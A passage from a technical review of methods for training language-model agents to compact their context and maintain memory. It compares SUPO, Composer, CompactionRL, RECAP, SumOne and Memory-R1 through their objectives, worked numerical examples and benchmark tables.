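| SUPO, unfinished runs included in the update | 45.3 | 44.0 | 10.7 |
| SUPO, average taken over contexts | 42.1 | 49.0 | 17.5 |

The CodeGym lead is four problems out of 128, so the result is better evidence that a much smaller context can suffice than that it improves accuracy. The lead on BrowseComp-Plus is 14 questions out of 100, but there the SUPO agent could use up to three times as many tokens in total and searched almost three times as often. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead came from better summaries and how much from more room to search.

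Including the unfinished runs caused a clearer failure. The model learned to finish more runs within one context, and its success rate on runs with summaries fell to zero during training. Lu and colleagues stopped the BrowseComp-Plus version after three passes through the training data instead of five because it had deteriorated.

Two CodeGym summaries, one from before training and one from after, give an idea of what the model learned. The agent had to compare the heights of 13 students in pairs and count the pairs that met a condition. Before training, its summary recorded a count of 28 but not which pairs it had already compared, so the agent couldn't tell where to continue. After training, the summary recorded a count of 41 and listed (5, 7) as the next pair to compare. If the agent took the pairs in order, 41 was the correct count at that point, although the summary wrongly gave (4,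 6) as the last pair compared.

The trained agent could also use more summaries than it was trained with. It scored 60.0% on BrowseComp-Plus when allowed up to 23 summaries instead of two. The untrained model also improved with more summaries, but its final score was lower. The paper appeared at ACL 2026 under a new title, *Beyond the Context Window*.

### Composer

Cursor has trained its coding models on runs with summaries since Composer 1.5, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cassano and Rush explain that when the context reaches a fixed length, Composer gets scratch space to think about what to keep before it writes the summary. It then resumes with that summary and information about the conversation's state, such as the plan, the remaining tasks and the number of earlier summaries.

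Every token the model writes in this chain receives the same final reward. In Cursor's case, the reward depends on whether the code passes tests, how concise it is, and whether it follows good engineering practice. Cursor also rewards style and communication and penalizes long runs. A summary that saves the agent from repeating ten searches can therefore earn credit even if the agent would have solved the task anyway.

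Cursor compares several runs of the same task, as SUPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose four runs all succeed, but two get a reward of 0.99 instead of 1.00 because they were a little longer. The advantages are +0.005 for the shorter runs and −0.005 for the longer ones. Dividing by the standard deviation would turn these into +1 and −1, so the summaries in the longer runs would be penalized as much as if those two runs had failed and the other two had succeeded.

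Cursor also disagrees with Lu and colleagues about overlong runs. It includes them in training because leaving them out brought no benefit in its small experiments. Both findings can be right. Lu and colleagues allowed only two summaries on BrowseComp-Plus, so an agent could easily run out, whereas Cursor reports that its summaries make overlong runs uncommon.

The tuned prompt that Cassano and Rush used for comparison was thousands of tokens long, with nearly a dozen sections on what to preserve, and the resulting contexts averaged more than 5,000 tokens. Composer's prompt was little more than "Please summarize the conversation", and its summaries were about 1,000 tokens long. On hard software tasks from CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, Composer's summaries halved the error from compaction, whether the harness compacted at 80,000 tokens or at 40,000.

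That is a good result for much shorter summaries, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Cassano and Rush don't define the error. If they mean the score lost through compaction, halving it could raise the score by two points or ten. The benchmark is also private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

Composer's CursorBench score rose from 38.0% for Composer 1 to 44.2% for Composer 1.5 and 61.3% for Composer 2, but this is weak evidence of the summaries' effect because Composer 2 also received further pretraining on code and large-scale reinforcement learning on other skills. Cursor used the same recipe for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

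### CompactionRL's objective

Li and colleagues had seen how much the choice of summariser matters, so CompactionRL trains one model both to do the task and to write the summaries. Like SUPO, it gives every segment the reward for the whole run, but it uses PPO and its critic instead of GRPO.

This makes the advantage depend on the situation. If the critic predicts a reward of 0.8 when the invoice agent starts its summary, and the run succeeds, the summary's advantage is about 0.2 before any discount. If two failed repairs had lowered the prediction to 0.2, the advantage would be about 0.8. SUPO does not vary the advantage within a run in this way. Li and colleagues consider the variation important because runs of the same task resume from different summaries and may have quite different chances of success.

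The model is then trained to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{(s,i)\in\mathcal{M}}\min\Big(\rho_{s,i}\,\hat{A}_{s,i},\;\text{clip}(\rho_{s,i},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{s,i}\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ contains every token the model wrote in the training batch, $s$ numbers the segment and $i$ the token within it. $\hat{A}$ is the advantage, and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. PPO limits the size of an update by clipping $\rho$. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.39, $\rho$ is 1.3. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and a positive advantage, the formula counts this as 1.2, so raising the probability further brings no gain.

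The factor $1/|\mathcal{M}|$ gives every token equal weight. The invoice run has segments of 6,000, 1,000 and 5,000 tokens, and the second is the summary. If each segment counted equally instead, a token in the first segment would have a weight of 1/18,000 and a token in the summary 1/3,000, six times as much. The summary would make up a third of the run's training signal, though it contains only a twelfth of the tokens. Runs with more compactions would also count for more than runs with fewer, because they have more segments.

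### The discount for later segments

The advantage needs another correction, because PPO discounts distant rewards. At each token, the critic's error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

where $V(x_t)$ is the reward the critic expects from context $x_t$, $r_t$ is any reward received at that token, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The token's advantage adds up the errors from there onwards, multiplying each by $\gamma\lambda$ once for every token of distance. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly later errors lose influence.

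For speed, the training program processes segments separately and places the final reward at the end of each. In the invoice run, it would treat the last token before the summary as if the tests had passed right then, although the agent still had 6,000 tokens to write. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantage within the segment, $A^{\text{loc}}$, by a discount for everything the model wrote in later segments:

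$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{loc}}_{s,i}$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of those later tokens. With an illustrative value of 0.9999 for $\gamma\lambda$, the reward at the end of segment one counts 1.0 without the correction and $0.9999^{6{,}000} \approx 0.55$ with it. At the end of the summary, with 5,000 tokens still to come, it counts about 0.61. Only the end of the last segment keeps the full 1.0.

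The actual training used $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the response, so the discount per token was milder for longer responses. If $l$ were all 12,000 tokens of the invoice run, the reward would count for about 0.72 of its full value at the end of segment one.

Li and colleagues describe the correction as an approximation. An exact calculation would pass the critic's errors back from each segment to the one before, which would prevent processing the segments in parallel. The approximation shrinks the whole advantage in an early segment, including the part from critic errors only a few tokens away, which an exact calculation would barely discount. So early work and early summaries influence training less than they would with an exact calculation.

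### What CompactionRL achieved

Li and colleagues trained two models, GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters, 64,000-token context) and GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters, 80,000-token context). Before this training, they fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on runs by the stronger GLM-4.7. Both models could compact their context up to three times per run. The researchers tested them on 200 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and all 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over three evaluations.

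| Model and training | Compaction in the test | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no further training | No | 47.3 ± 2.7 | 14.6 ± 1.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, no further training | Yes | 50.5 ± 1.2 | 13.5 ± 0.9 |
| RL without compaction | No | 52.5 ± 2.5 | 16.9 ± 2.4 |
| RL without compaction | Yes | 48.2 ± 0.5 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens left out of the update | Yes | 54.5 ± 1.2 | 12.4 ± 0.0 |
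| CompactionRL | Yes | 56.0 ± 0.4 | 20.2 ± 0.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no further training | No | 57.8 ± 2.1 | 18.0 ± 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, no further training | Yes | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| RL without compaction | No | 58.3 ± 0.6 | 20.2 ± 3.7 |
| RL without compaction | Yes | 62.5 ± 1.1 | 23.6 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens left out of the update | Yes | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 21.7 ± 2.8 |
| CompactionRL | Yes | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

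CompactionRL scored highest on both benchmarks with both models. It raised the two models' scores by 5.5 and 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6.7 and 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench, compared with the same models using compaction before training.

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the improvement remained when summary tokens were left out of the update. GLM-4.7-Flash gained 4.0 points from training on compacted runs without those tokens and another 1.5 when they were included. For GLM-4.5-Air, the gains were 4.7 and 1.9 points. An extra 1.5 points is three tasks out of 200, which could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, training without the summary tokens changed almost nothing, while including them added 7.8 and 4.5 points, or about seven and four tasks. Most of the evidence for training the summaries therefore comes from this small benchmark.

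The standard deviations come from repeated tests of one trained model, so they don't measure how much results might vary between training runs. Li and colleagues repeated the training with two random seeds and report similar performance, but give no figures.

Compaction also occurred on only 79 of the 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, counting every task where at least one of the two versions of GLM-4.5-Air compacted, the one trained with CompactionRL or the one trained without compaction. On the tasks where both compacted, the CompactionRL version solved 38.10% and the other solved 28.57%. These percentages are consistent with eight and six tasks out of 21, so the comparison may depend on a difference of two tasks.

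Li and colleagues then removed parts of the method from the training of GLM-4.5-Air and tested each version with compaction.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| SUPO | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL without equal weight per token | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
| CompactionRL without the discount for later segments | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |
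| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |

Training achieved almost nothing without equal weight per token. The discount mattered less, but removing it still lowered scores by more than three points on each benchmark. In the comparison with SUPO, each method used about 11,000 runs and 450 million generated tokens. However, Li and colleagues implemented SUPO themselves, and its developers might have tuned it better for this work.

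### Trained summaries or a longer window

Li and colleagues tested whether doubling the window length makes training with summaries unnecessary. They trained GLM-4.5-Air without compaction in a window of 160,000 tokens, then tested each version both in that window and with compaction at 80,000 tokens.

| Training | SWE-bench, compaction | SWE-bench, 160,000-token window | Terminal-Bench, compaction | Terminal-Bench, 160,000-token window |
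|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 59.5 ± 1.6 | 21.3 ± 1.6 | 20.6 ± 2.1 |
| RL in the longer window | 62.8 ± 2.8 | 64.0 ± 0.8 | 23.2 ± 2.8 | 22.1 ± 1.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 61.8 ± 1.5 | 26.2 ± 2.1 | 24.2 ± 1.4 |

When each model ran in the setting it had trained for, CompactionRL scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, or about five tasks, and 4.1 points higher on Terminal-Bench. But three compactions at 80,000 tokens allow up to 320,000 tokens in total, twice as many as the longer window allows.

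A single long window can do better than several shorter ones linked by summaries, even when the total number of tokens is the same. One baseline in *RECAP* trains Qwen3.5-4B with a shared outcome reward, much as SUPO does, using a window of 32,000 tokens and up to three compactions. It reached 58.2% on BrowseComp-Plus and 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. The same model trained in a single window of 128,000 tokens reached 63.8% and 55.5%. Sun and colleagues also found that a window ten times as long did slightly better than summaries. Training an agent with summaries therefore mainly helps it work beyond the window it has, or do nearly as well in a shorter window that takes less compute.

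*RECAP*'s baseline also shows that much of the apparent gain from learned summaries can come from practice at the task itself. Training with summaries raised the model's score on the research questions by 17.5 points, from 40.7% to 58.2%, but training without summaries, in the long window, raised it by 14.6 points, from 49.2% to 63.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, training with summaries added only one point, from 45.8% to 46.8%, while training in the long window added 5.7.

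Other results are mixed too. Yang and colleagues' version of SUPO scored lower on BCP-Multi after training than before. *AutoCompact* includes a separate run of CompactionRL on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with compaction at only 16,000 tokens. The trained model solved 32.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 28.8% for the untrained model with compaction and 30.4% for the untrained model with its full history. On SWE-PolyBench Verified, a collection of repairs in several programming languages, the corresponding figures were 19.8%, 18.6% and 19.5%. CompactionRL helped on both benchmarks, but by less than Li and colleagues' results suggest.

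*AutoCompact*'s own agent provides more direct evidence that an outcome reward can improve the content of summaries. The agent first learned from corrected examples and was then rewarded only for passing tests. During the second stage, the share of summaries that left out relevant facts about the task or the code fell from 3.1% to 0.2%, and the share without a concrete next step fell from 8.2% to 2.2%. These figures come from a keyword search with manual spot checks, which is better at finding missing information than false information.

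### When training and use differ

Li and colleagues trained two models without compaction, then tested them with and without it. Compaction hurt the smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and helped the larger, GLM-4.5-Air. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained GLM-4.7-Flash solved 52.5% of tasks in a single context window but 48.2% when the harness could compact its context, which was worse than the untrained model with compaction. GLM-4.5-Air improved from 58.3% to 62.5%. On Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 16.9% to 12.4%, while GLM-4.5-Air rose from 20.2% to 23.6%.

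Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The models differ in size, window length and earlier fine-tuning, any of which could be responsible. *RECAP* reports another case of poor transfer, in which the Qwen3.5-4B model trained in a 128,000-token window lost considerable accuracy when it had to compact in shorter windows.

Part of the reason may be that a model adapts to the limit it trains under. In Lu and colleagues' BrowseComp-Plus experiment, the agent without summaries made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on. GLM-4.5-Air also wrote less reasoning per turn when it trained without compaction and more when it trained with CompactionRL. An agent that has learned to keep its runs short may stop early even when compaction gives it room to continue. It also hasn't practiced resuming work from a summary.

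The mismatch also occurs in the other direction, when a model trained with compaction runs without it. Without compaction, the CompactionRL version of GLM-4.5-Air solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified, only slightly more than the 57.8% it solved before training. Allowing one compaction raised this to 65.3%, and allowing three raised it to 66.4%. Li and colleagues list this weak transfer to a single window as a limitation of their method, along with the approximate discount.

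Smaller changes did less harm. With a context of 32,000 tokens instead of 80,000, the same model solved 63.0%. When the harness kept none of the recent turns word for word, the score was 66.0%, almost the same as with the usual two. These results and SUPO's success with extra summaries suggest that a trained agent can cope better with more frequent compaction, or with fewer recent turns kept word for word, than with no compaction.

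Cursor tries to avoid the problem by training Composer in the harness its customers use. It runs a copy of its product's servers for training, so that tools such as code search behave as they will for customers. A few differences are deliberate; for example, some tools check their inputs more strictly during training to teach the model to be precise.

Developers who use a trained model in their own harness can be less sure that its learned skill will carry over. Pi, for instance, requests its summaries separately, whereas Composer learned to summarise within the conversation. *AutoCompact* and the study by Li and colleagues each used one harness throughout, so neither measured how much of the skill carries over to another.

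## Giving the summary its own training signal

An outcome reward is so noisy that it can hide even a large improvement in a summary. Suppose that mentioning the trouble with refunds raises the invoice agent's chance of success from 40% to 50%. A developer would need about 200 runs with each version of the summary to clearly distinguish that difference from chance, and SUPO compares eight runs. Several methods therefore score the summary on something it affects more directly than the final result.

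### FoldAct's diagnosis

*FoldAct* (Shao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why ordinary training handles summaries badly. First, summaries are short. If they make up 10% of the tokens, they supply about 10% of the training signal, even though the rest of the run depends on them. Second, each update changes the summaries, and therefore the contexts the agent works from. If the summaries get worse, the agent fails more often, and the next update trains it on those failures.

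Shao and colleagues argue that this second effect violates a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that observations don't depend on the policy. That seems too strong, because an agent's actions always influence what it observes next, and SUPO's derivation shows that the gradient remains valid if compaction is a fixed rule for building the next context. The effect is still a practical danger, because a small change to a summary alters the input to every later token. Shao and colleagues' first point also needs care, because giving summary tokens more weight is evidently not enough on its own. Li and colleagues lost nearly all the benefit of CompactionRL when they weighted segments equally, which gives each token in a short summary more influence.

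FoldAct calculates separate losses for summary tokens and action tokens, each with its own rewards. A summary loses 0.2 if there was no information to summarise, and gains 0.2 if the agent uses it and the run succeeds. Because the bonus still depends on the final result, a summary that didn't help can also earn it in a successful run.

A third loss compares the model working from the summary with a copy of itself that has the full history in context. The training program keeps that history, calculates how probable the model's output is in each case, and penalises the divergence between the two sets of probabilities.

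This consistency loss kept training stable when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a document collection. Without it, the model began to write long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173. With the loss, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 26.7% to 29.5% on the HotpotQA question set but fell slightly on PopQA, from 29.2% to 29.0%. Shao and colleagues reported no experiment without the separate summary loss, so its contribution is unknown.

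The comparison also raised the time per training step from 98 to 934 seconds and peak memory from 85 to 406 gigabytes, even though the program trained on only half of the turns.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outcome reward but uses the summaries to divide it among the agent's earlier steps. In each summary, the model cites the important turns, and the algorithm compares these citations across runs of the same task. If at least two successful runs cite a similar search and no failed run does, that search gets extra credit. Summaries in successful runs also get extra credit, whatever their quality. On 83 held-out questions from BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B scored 8.5 points (about seven questions) higher than with the best competing method.

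### How RECAP measures a summary

*RECAP* uses the comparison with the full history to score the summary itself, on the principle that the agent should behave after compaction as it would have with the text the summary replaced.

After the harness replaces the invoice agent's context with a summary, the agent continues until the next compaction or the end of the run. The training program then passes this continuation through the same model again, with the old context in front of it instead of the summary. In this pass, the model only assigns probabilities to tokens it has already written, so each token has two probabilities, one under the summary and one under the old context.

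The distortion of a summary $m$ is the total divergence between the two:

$$D(m) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde{h}, x_{<j})\;\big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h, x_{<j})\big)\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the context before replacement, $\tilde{h}$ the context after it, and $x_{<j}$ the part of the continuation before token $j$. The sum covers every token the agent writes in the continuation. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Training holds the right-hand distribution fixed, so the update pulls the agent's behaviour under the summary toward its behaviour under the old context.

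Suppose that the agent has two possible next steps. With the old context, it would run the refund tests with probability 0.6 and edit the tax code with probability 0.4. After a summary that omits refunds, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is

$$0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} + 0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} \approx 0.33$$

If a better summary gives each step a probability of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.02.

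The full objective combines task success with low distortion:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[D(m)]$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward and $\lambda$ sets how much the distortion counts.

The method needs a model that can process a longer context during training than it will in use. With a working limit of 32,000 tokens, the old context and the continuation together can approach 64,000. If an agent already fills the model's entire window, its developer would have to make it compact earlier to train this way.

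### The two parts of the gradient

A change to the model's parameters can reduce distortion in two ways. It can make better summaries more likely, or it can change how the agent acts after a given summary. The gradient therefore has two terms:

$$-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[D(m)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-D(m)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(m\mid h)\big]}_{\text{summary term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\nabla D(m)\big]}_{\text{continuation term}}$$

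The summary term is ordinary reinforcement learning with $-D(m)$ as the reward. Every token in the summary gets the same advantage, which depends on how the summary's reward compares with those of summaries from other runs at the same point. If the two summaries above came from two runs of the invoice task, the one that mentions refunds would get an advantage of about +0.31 and the other about −0.31. But runs have usually taken different paths by the time they compact, so a summary may score badly because its history was harder to shorten.

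The continuation term trains the agent's later actions. It is a form of on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs while a second model, or a better-informed copy, scores each token. Here the copy is the same model with the old context. The advantage of token $x_j$ is

$$A_j = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(x_j\mid h, x_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(x_j\mid \tilde{h}, x_{<j})}$$

Suppose the agent chooses the refund tests. The first token of that choice has a probability of 0.6 with the full history and 0.2 with the summary, so its advantage is $\ln(0.6/0.2) = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, and training makes it more probable after this summary. If the agent starts editing the tax code instead, the first token of that edit has an advantage of $\ln(0.4/0.8) \approx -0.69$, and training makes it less probable. Unlike an outcome reward, this signal distinguishes between tokens in the same run.

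The continuation term is an approximation because *RECAP*'s gradient leaves out the effect of policy changes on which continuations the agent produces. The paper's pseudocode also divides each token's advantage by the length of the continuation. For a 5,000-token continuation, with the $\lambda$ of 0.03 that the coding experiments used, an advantage of 1.10 shrinks to about 0.000007, whereas task advantages are often around 1. If the actual code does the same, the continuation term would matter most on tasks where every run in the group has the same outcome and the task advantage is therefore zero.

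The continuation term can also train the agent to act on information it no longer has. If a file name appeared only in the old context, for example, training rewards the agent for guessing it. Some actions are good habits even without support from the summary, such as running the refund tests after a change to rounding when the summary doesn't mention refunds. *RECAP* doesn't test whether the agent learns to guess missing information.

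### What RECAP achieved

The baseline was the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on summaries with the outcome reward alone, in the same 32,000-token window. *RECAP* raised accuracy from 58.2% to 62.8% on BrowseComp-Plus and from 46.8% to 51.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On BrowseComp-Plus, it came within a point of the model trained in a single 128,000-token window, and on SWE-bench Verified, it closed about half the gap between the baseline and that model. Training took roughly as long as it did for the baseline.

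The coding result rests on more evidence, because 4.3 points is about 21 tasks out of 500, while 4.6 points is seven questions out of 150. But the coding result depends heavily on $\lambda$. With the four values of $\lambda$ tested, the model solved 51.1%, 46.3%, 46.5% and 49.8% of the tasks, so two of the four scored slightly below the baseline. The best value led on the separate validation set by one problem out of 100. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four values beat the baseline.

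*RECAP* also tested its trained models at other window sizes, with a total of 128,000 tokens each time. With a 16,000-token window, an agent may have to compact seven times. The models' accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus stayed between 60% and 63% at window sizes from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and their lead over models trained only with outcome rewards was largest at 16,000. This is what one would expect if the training had improved how the agent hands over its work.

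The next table adds the two terms separately.

| Training signal | BrowseComp-Plus, % | SWE-bench Verified, % | Average summary length, BrowseComp-Plus | Average summary length, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 | 1,146 | 966 |
| With the summary term | 56.7 | 47.9 | 1,788 | 917 |
| With the continuation term | 60.3 | 47.1 | 468 | 557 |
| With both | 62.8 | 51.1 | 709 | 1,003 |

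Rewarding the summary directly did little to help by itself. On BrowseComp-Plus, it produced much longer summaries and slightly lower accuracy. One plausible reason is that copying more of the old context can reduce distortion, and *RECAP* has no penalty for length. The continuation term alone helped more on the research questions but hardly at all on the coding tasks. Most of the coding gain appeared only when the two terms were combined. However, each result seems to come from a single trained model, so this interaction needs confirmation.

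### SumOne and reconstruction

*SUMONE* rewards a summary for the information it preserves, regardless of what the agent does next. It trains a separate summariser, based on Qwen3.5-2B, on about 5,000 pieces of agent history from web searches and software repairs.

The training program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads the summary and the remaining text and tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks. Another model then compares each reconstruction with the original. It scores recall, the share of the original content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision, the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The reward is

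$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $r_i$ and $p_i$ are the recall and precision for block $i$, $|S|$ is the length of the summary and $L_{\max}$ the maximum length. If average recall is 0.7, average precision is 0.8, and the summary uses half its allowance, the reward is 1.5 − 0.05 = 1.45 with the paper's preferred $\lambda$ of 0.1. Training needs no test results and no copy of the agent that will use the summaries.

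The main experiments gave the summaries to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which worked on research questions from DeepSearchQA and tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Scores run from 0 to 1, and costs are in dollars per task.

| Context | DeepSearchQA score | Cost | SWE-bench score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.52 | 0.170 | 0.63 | 0.286 |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | 0.044 | 0.56 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 0.29 | 0.031 | 0.51 | 0.073 |
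| SumOne | 0.48 | 0.038 | 0.59 | 0.071 |

SumOne scored 0.04 lower on each benchmark than an agent that kept its full history, and it cut the estimated cost by 78% and 75%. The true savings are probably smaller, because the estimates ignore providers' discounts for repeated text, which benefit the full-history agent most.

The reconstruction test seems to matter. When a model judged the summaries directly, without reconstruction, training raised the scores only to 0.41 and 0.54. SumOne's accuracy advantage over the agent's own summaries became less consistent once the agent was trained on its task with reinforcement learning. The agent's own summaries then scored 0.57 on DeepSearchQA and 0.65 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.55 and 0.68 for SumOne.

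SumOne still loses a lot of information. On LongMemEval-S, a test of memory for long chat histories, it scored 0.47, compared with 0.77 for the full history and 0.43 for the untrained summariser. An agent can evidently finish many coding tasks without details it would need to answer questions about its past.

### Success, behaviour or information

The table below applies the three training targets to details in the invoice agent's old context. The entries are inferred from how each reward works, not taken from experiments.

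| Detail | Success | Behaviour | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed repair that the agent might try again | Rewarded if remembering it changes the result | Rewarded if it changes the next actions | Rewarded |
| A long file listing that nobody needs again | Not rewarded | Hardly rewarded | Rewarded |
| A mistaken theory about the tax table | Penalised if it causes failures | Rewarded while the agent would act on it | Rewarded |
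| A user's instruction that doesn't matter yet | Rewarded only if the final score later depends on it | Not rewarded | Rewarded if a hidden block contains it |

Training a summary to reconstruct the history treats a file listing and a failed repair alike, so under a length limit each takes space from the other. *FOCUS* (2026) objects that an agent's compressed history needs only information relevant to its future decisions. But a summariser that learns from one agent's next actions may discard information that another task would need.

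The agent's behaviour can also provide the training signal for a separate summariser. In *CoMem*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser with four billion parameters and left the agent unchanged. The summariser earned a higher reward the more similar the agent's next action with the summary was to its next action with the full history. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent GLM-4.7 solved 58.3% of tasks with summaries from the untrained summariser, 62.7% after this training and 69.0% with the full history. *CoACT* (2026) found a similar benefit when compressing tool results for coding agents. Without a reward for preserving the agent's actions, training favoured shorter text even when the shorter text made the agent perform worse.

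*SUMONE* reports that its summariser scored 0.48 on search (DeepSearchQA), against 0.32 for CoMem. The gap was smaller on coding (SWE-bench Verified), at 0.59 against 0.57. On LongMemEval-S, CoMem scored only 0.31 overall, below the untrained summariser, though it beat SumOne on questions about facts that had changed. This fits the idea that behaviour training teaches a summariser to keep what the current task needs and drop the rest, but the comparison comes from SumOne's developers.

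### When the full history is a poor guide

A model can be wrong even with its full history, and a behaviour target trains the summary to preserve its mistakes. If the invoice agent has wrongly concluded that the tax table is corrupt, a summary that led it to reconsider would increase distortion and receive a lower reward. *RECAP* can correct this only through the outcome reward, which is noisy.

An agent sometimes performs better with a summary than with its full history. In CoMem, the agent DeepSWE solved 41.0% of coding tasks with summaries and 40.4% with its full history, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On web research questions, GLM-4.7 scored 32.0% with summaries and 28.1% without them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to irrelevant web text distracting the agent.

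Yi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks*, found that the best amount of history depends on the agent. They trained a separate model to edit the context of four unchanged agents. They rewarded this editor for correct final answers and penalised it for signs of poor editing, such as the agent repeating a tool call exactly. Average accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 24.2% to 33.6%. The editor learned to preserve more of the original text for stronger agents and to compress more heavily for weaker ones. A weak agent's behaviour with its full history would therefore be a poor target to copy. The target was probably sound in *RECAP*'s experiments, since Qwen3.5-4B did better in a long window than with summaries even before training.

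Behaviour training may also fail to penalise a summary that omits a constraint. This is an inference from *RECAP*'s method, and the paper's experiments don't test it. The harness keeps the original task instruction word for word, so a constraint in the user's first message isn't lost. But suppose the user later tells the invoice agent not to touch the archive of old invoices, and the next summary omits that instruction. If the agent spends the next segment editing the rounding code, its probabilities are almost the same with and without the instruction, so distortion stays near zero and training treats the summary as good.

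After the next compaction, *RECAP* can no longer detect the loss, because it compares the second summary with the context just before it, which contains the first summary but not the user's instruction. Neither the second summary nor that older context contains a reason to keep the archive, so if the agent then deletes it, the deletion adds little distortion. *RECAP* also passes no signal from later segments back to earlier summaries.

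The summary might get only a weak signal even if the archive came up immediately. Suppose the agent writes the first token of a delete command with a probability of 0.5 under the summary and 0.01 under the old context. The continuation term gives that token an advantage of $\ln(0.01/0.5) \approx -3.9$ before any scaling. But in the pseudocode, the summary's reward is an average over the whole continuation, so in a segment of 5,000 tokens, this token lowers the reward by less than 0.001.

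## Training agents to keep memory files

A memory file helps only if the agent recognises that a fact will matter later, saves it, and opens the file again in time to use it. The first projects to train this behaviour gave models special memory commands, while later ones train models to keep notes with ordinary shell commands.

### Dedicated memory operations

Memory-R1, a system from 2025, trains a model to manage a store of short entries with four operations: add, update, delete and no-op, which changes nothing. In the invoice task, the agent might add an entry about the failing refund test, update "the code rounds once" to "the code rounds twice", delete a mistaken theory about the tax table, and choose no-op after a routine file listing. The reward depends on whether a second model later answers a question correctly using the store. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (Fei, Kang and colleagues, 2026)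 points out that Memory-R1 trains this second model too, so the score can rise because the second model gets better at using the store, even if the entries don't improve.

Mem-alpha, also from 2025, adds direct checks on the format and quality of each memory operation and a reward for keeping the store compact. But all the operations in a run still share the credit for correct answers, and many entries get no useful signal because no question depends on them.

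Fei and colleagues tried to assign credit to individual memory writes. Their model writes memories for three existing memory systems, processing a conversation in chunks of about ten exchanges. A frozen model answers questions from the stored memories and another grades the answers, so only a change in the stored memories can change the score. Some questions test a fact introduced in a particular chunk. Others need facts from several chunks, and the training data identify the source of each fact so that the algorithm can credit the right chunks. A penalty discourages the model from storing everything.

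The algorithm then compares eight attempts chunk by chunk. If there were only two attempts, the first might score 0.9 on one chunk and 0.4 on the next, while the second scored 0.5 and 0.8. Both total 1.3, so the model would learn nothing from a comparison of whole attempts. Comparing each score with the average for its chunk gives the first attempt +0.2 and then −0.2 before scaling, and the second the reverse. Training continues from the store with the highest total score, so the model trains with memories it wrote itself, including any faults in them.

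On fixed samples containing 20% of the test questions, the trained model averaged 55.49% across four memory systems, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5. One of the four systems wasn't used in its training. A lead of less than a point is slight evidence of better memories. But the trained model uses only about three billion parameters per token, so matching a much larger model would make such systems cheaper to run. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crediting individual chunks.

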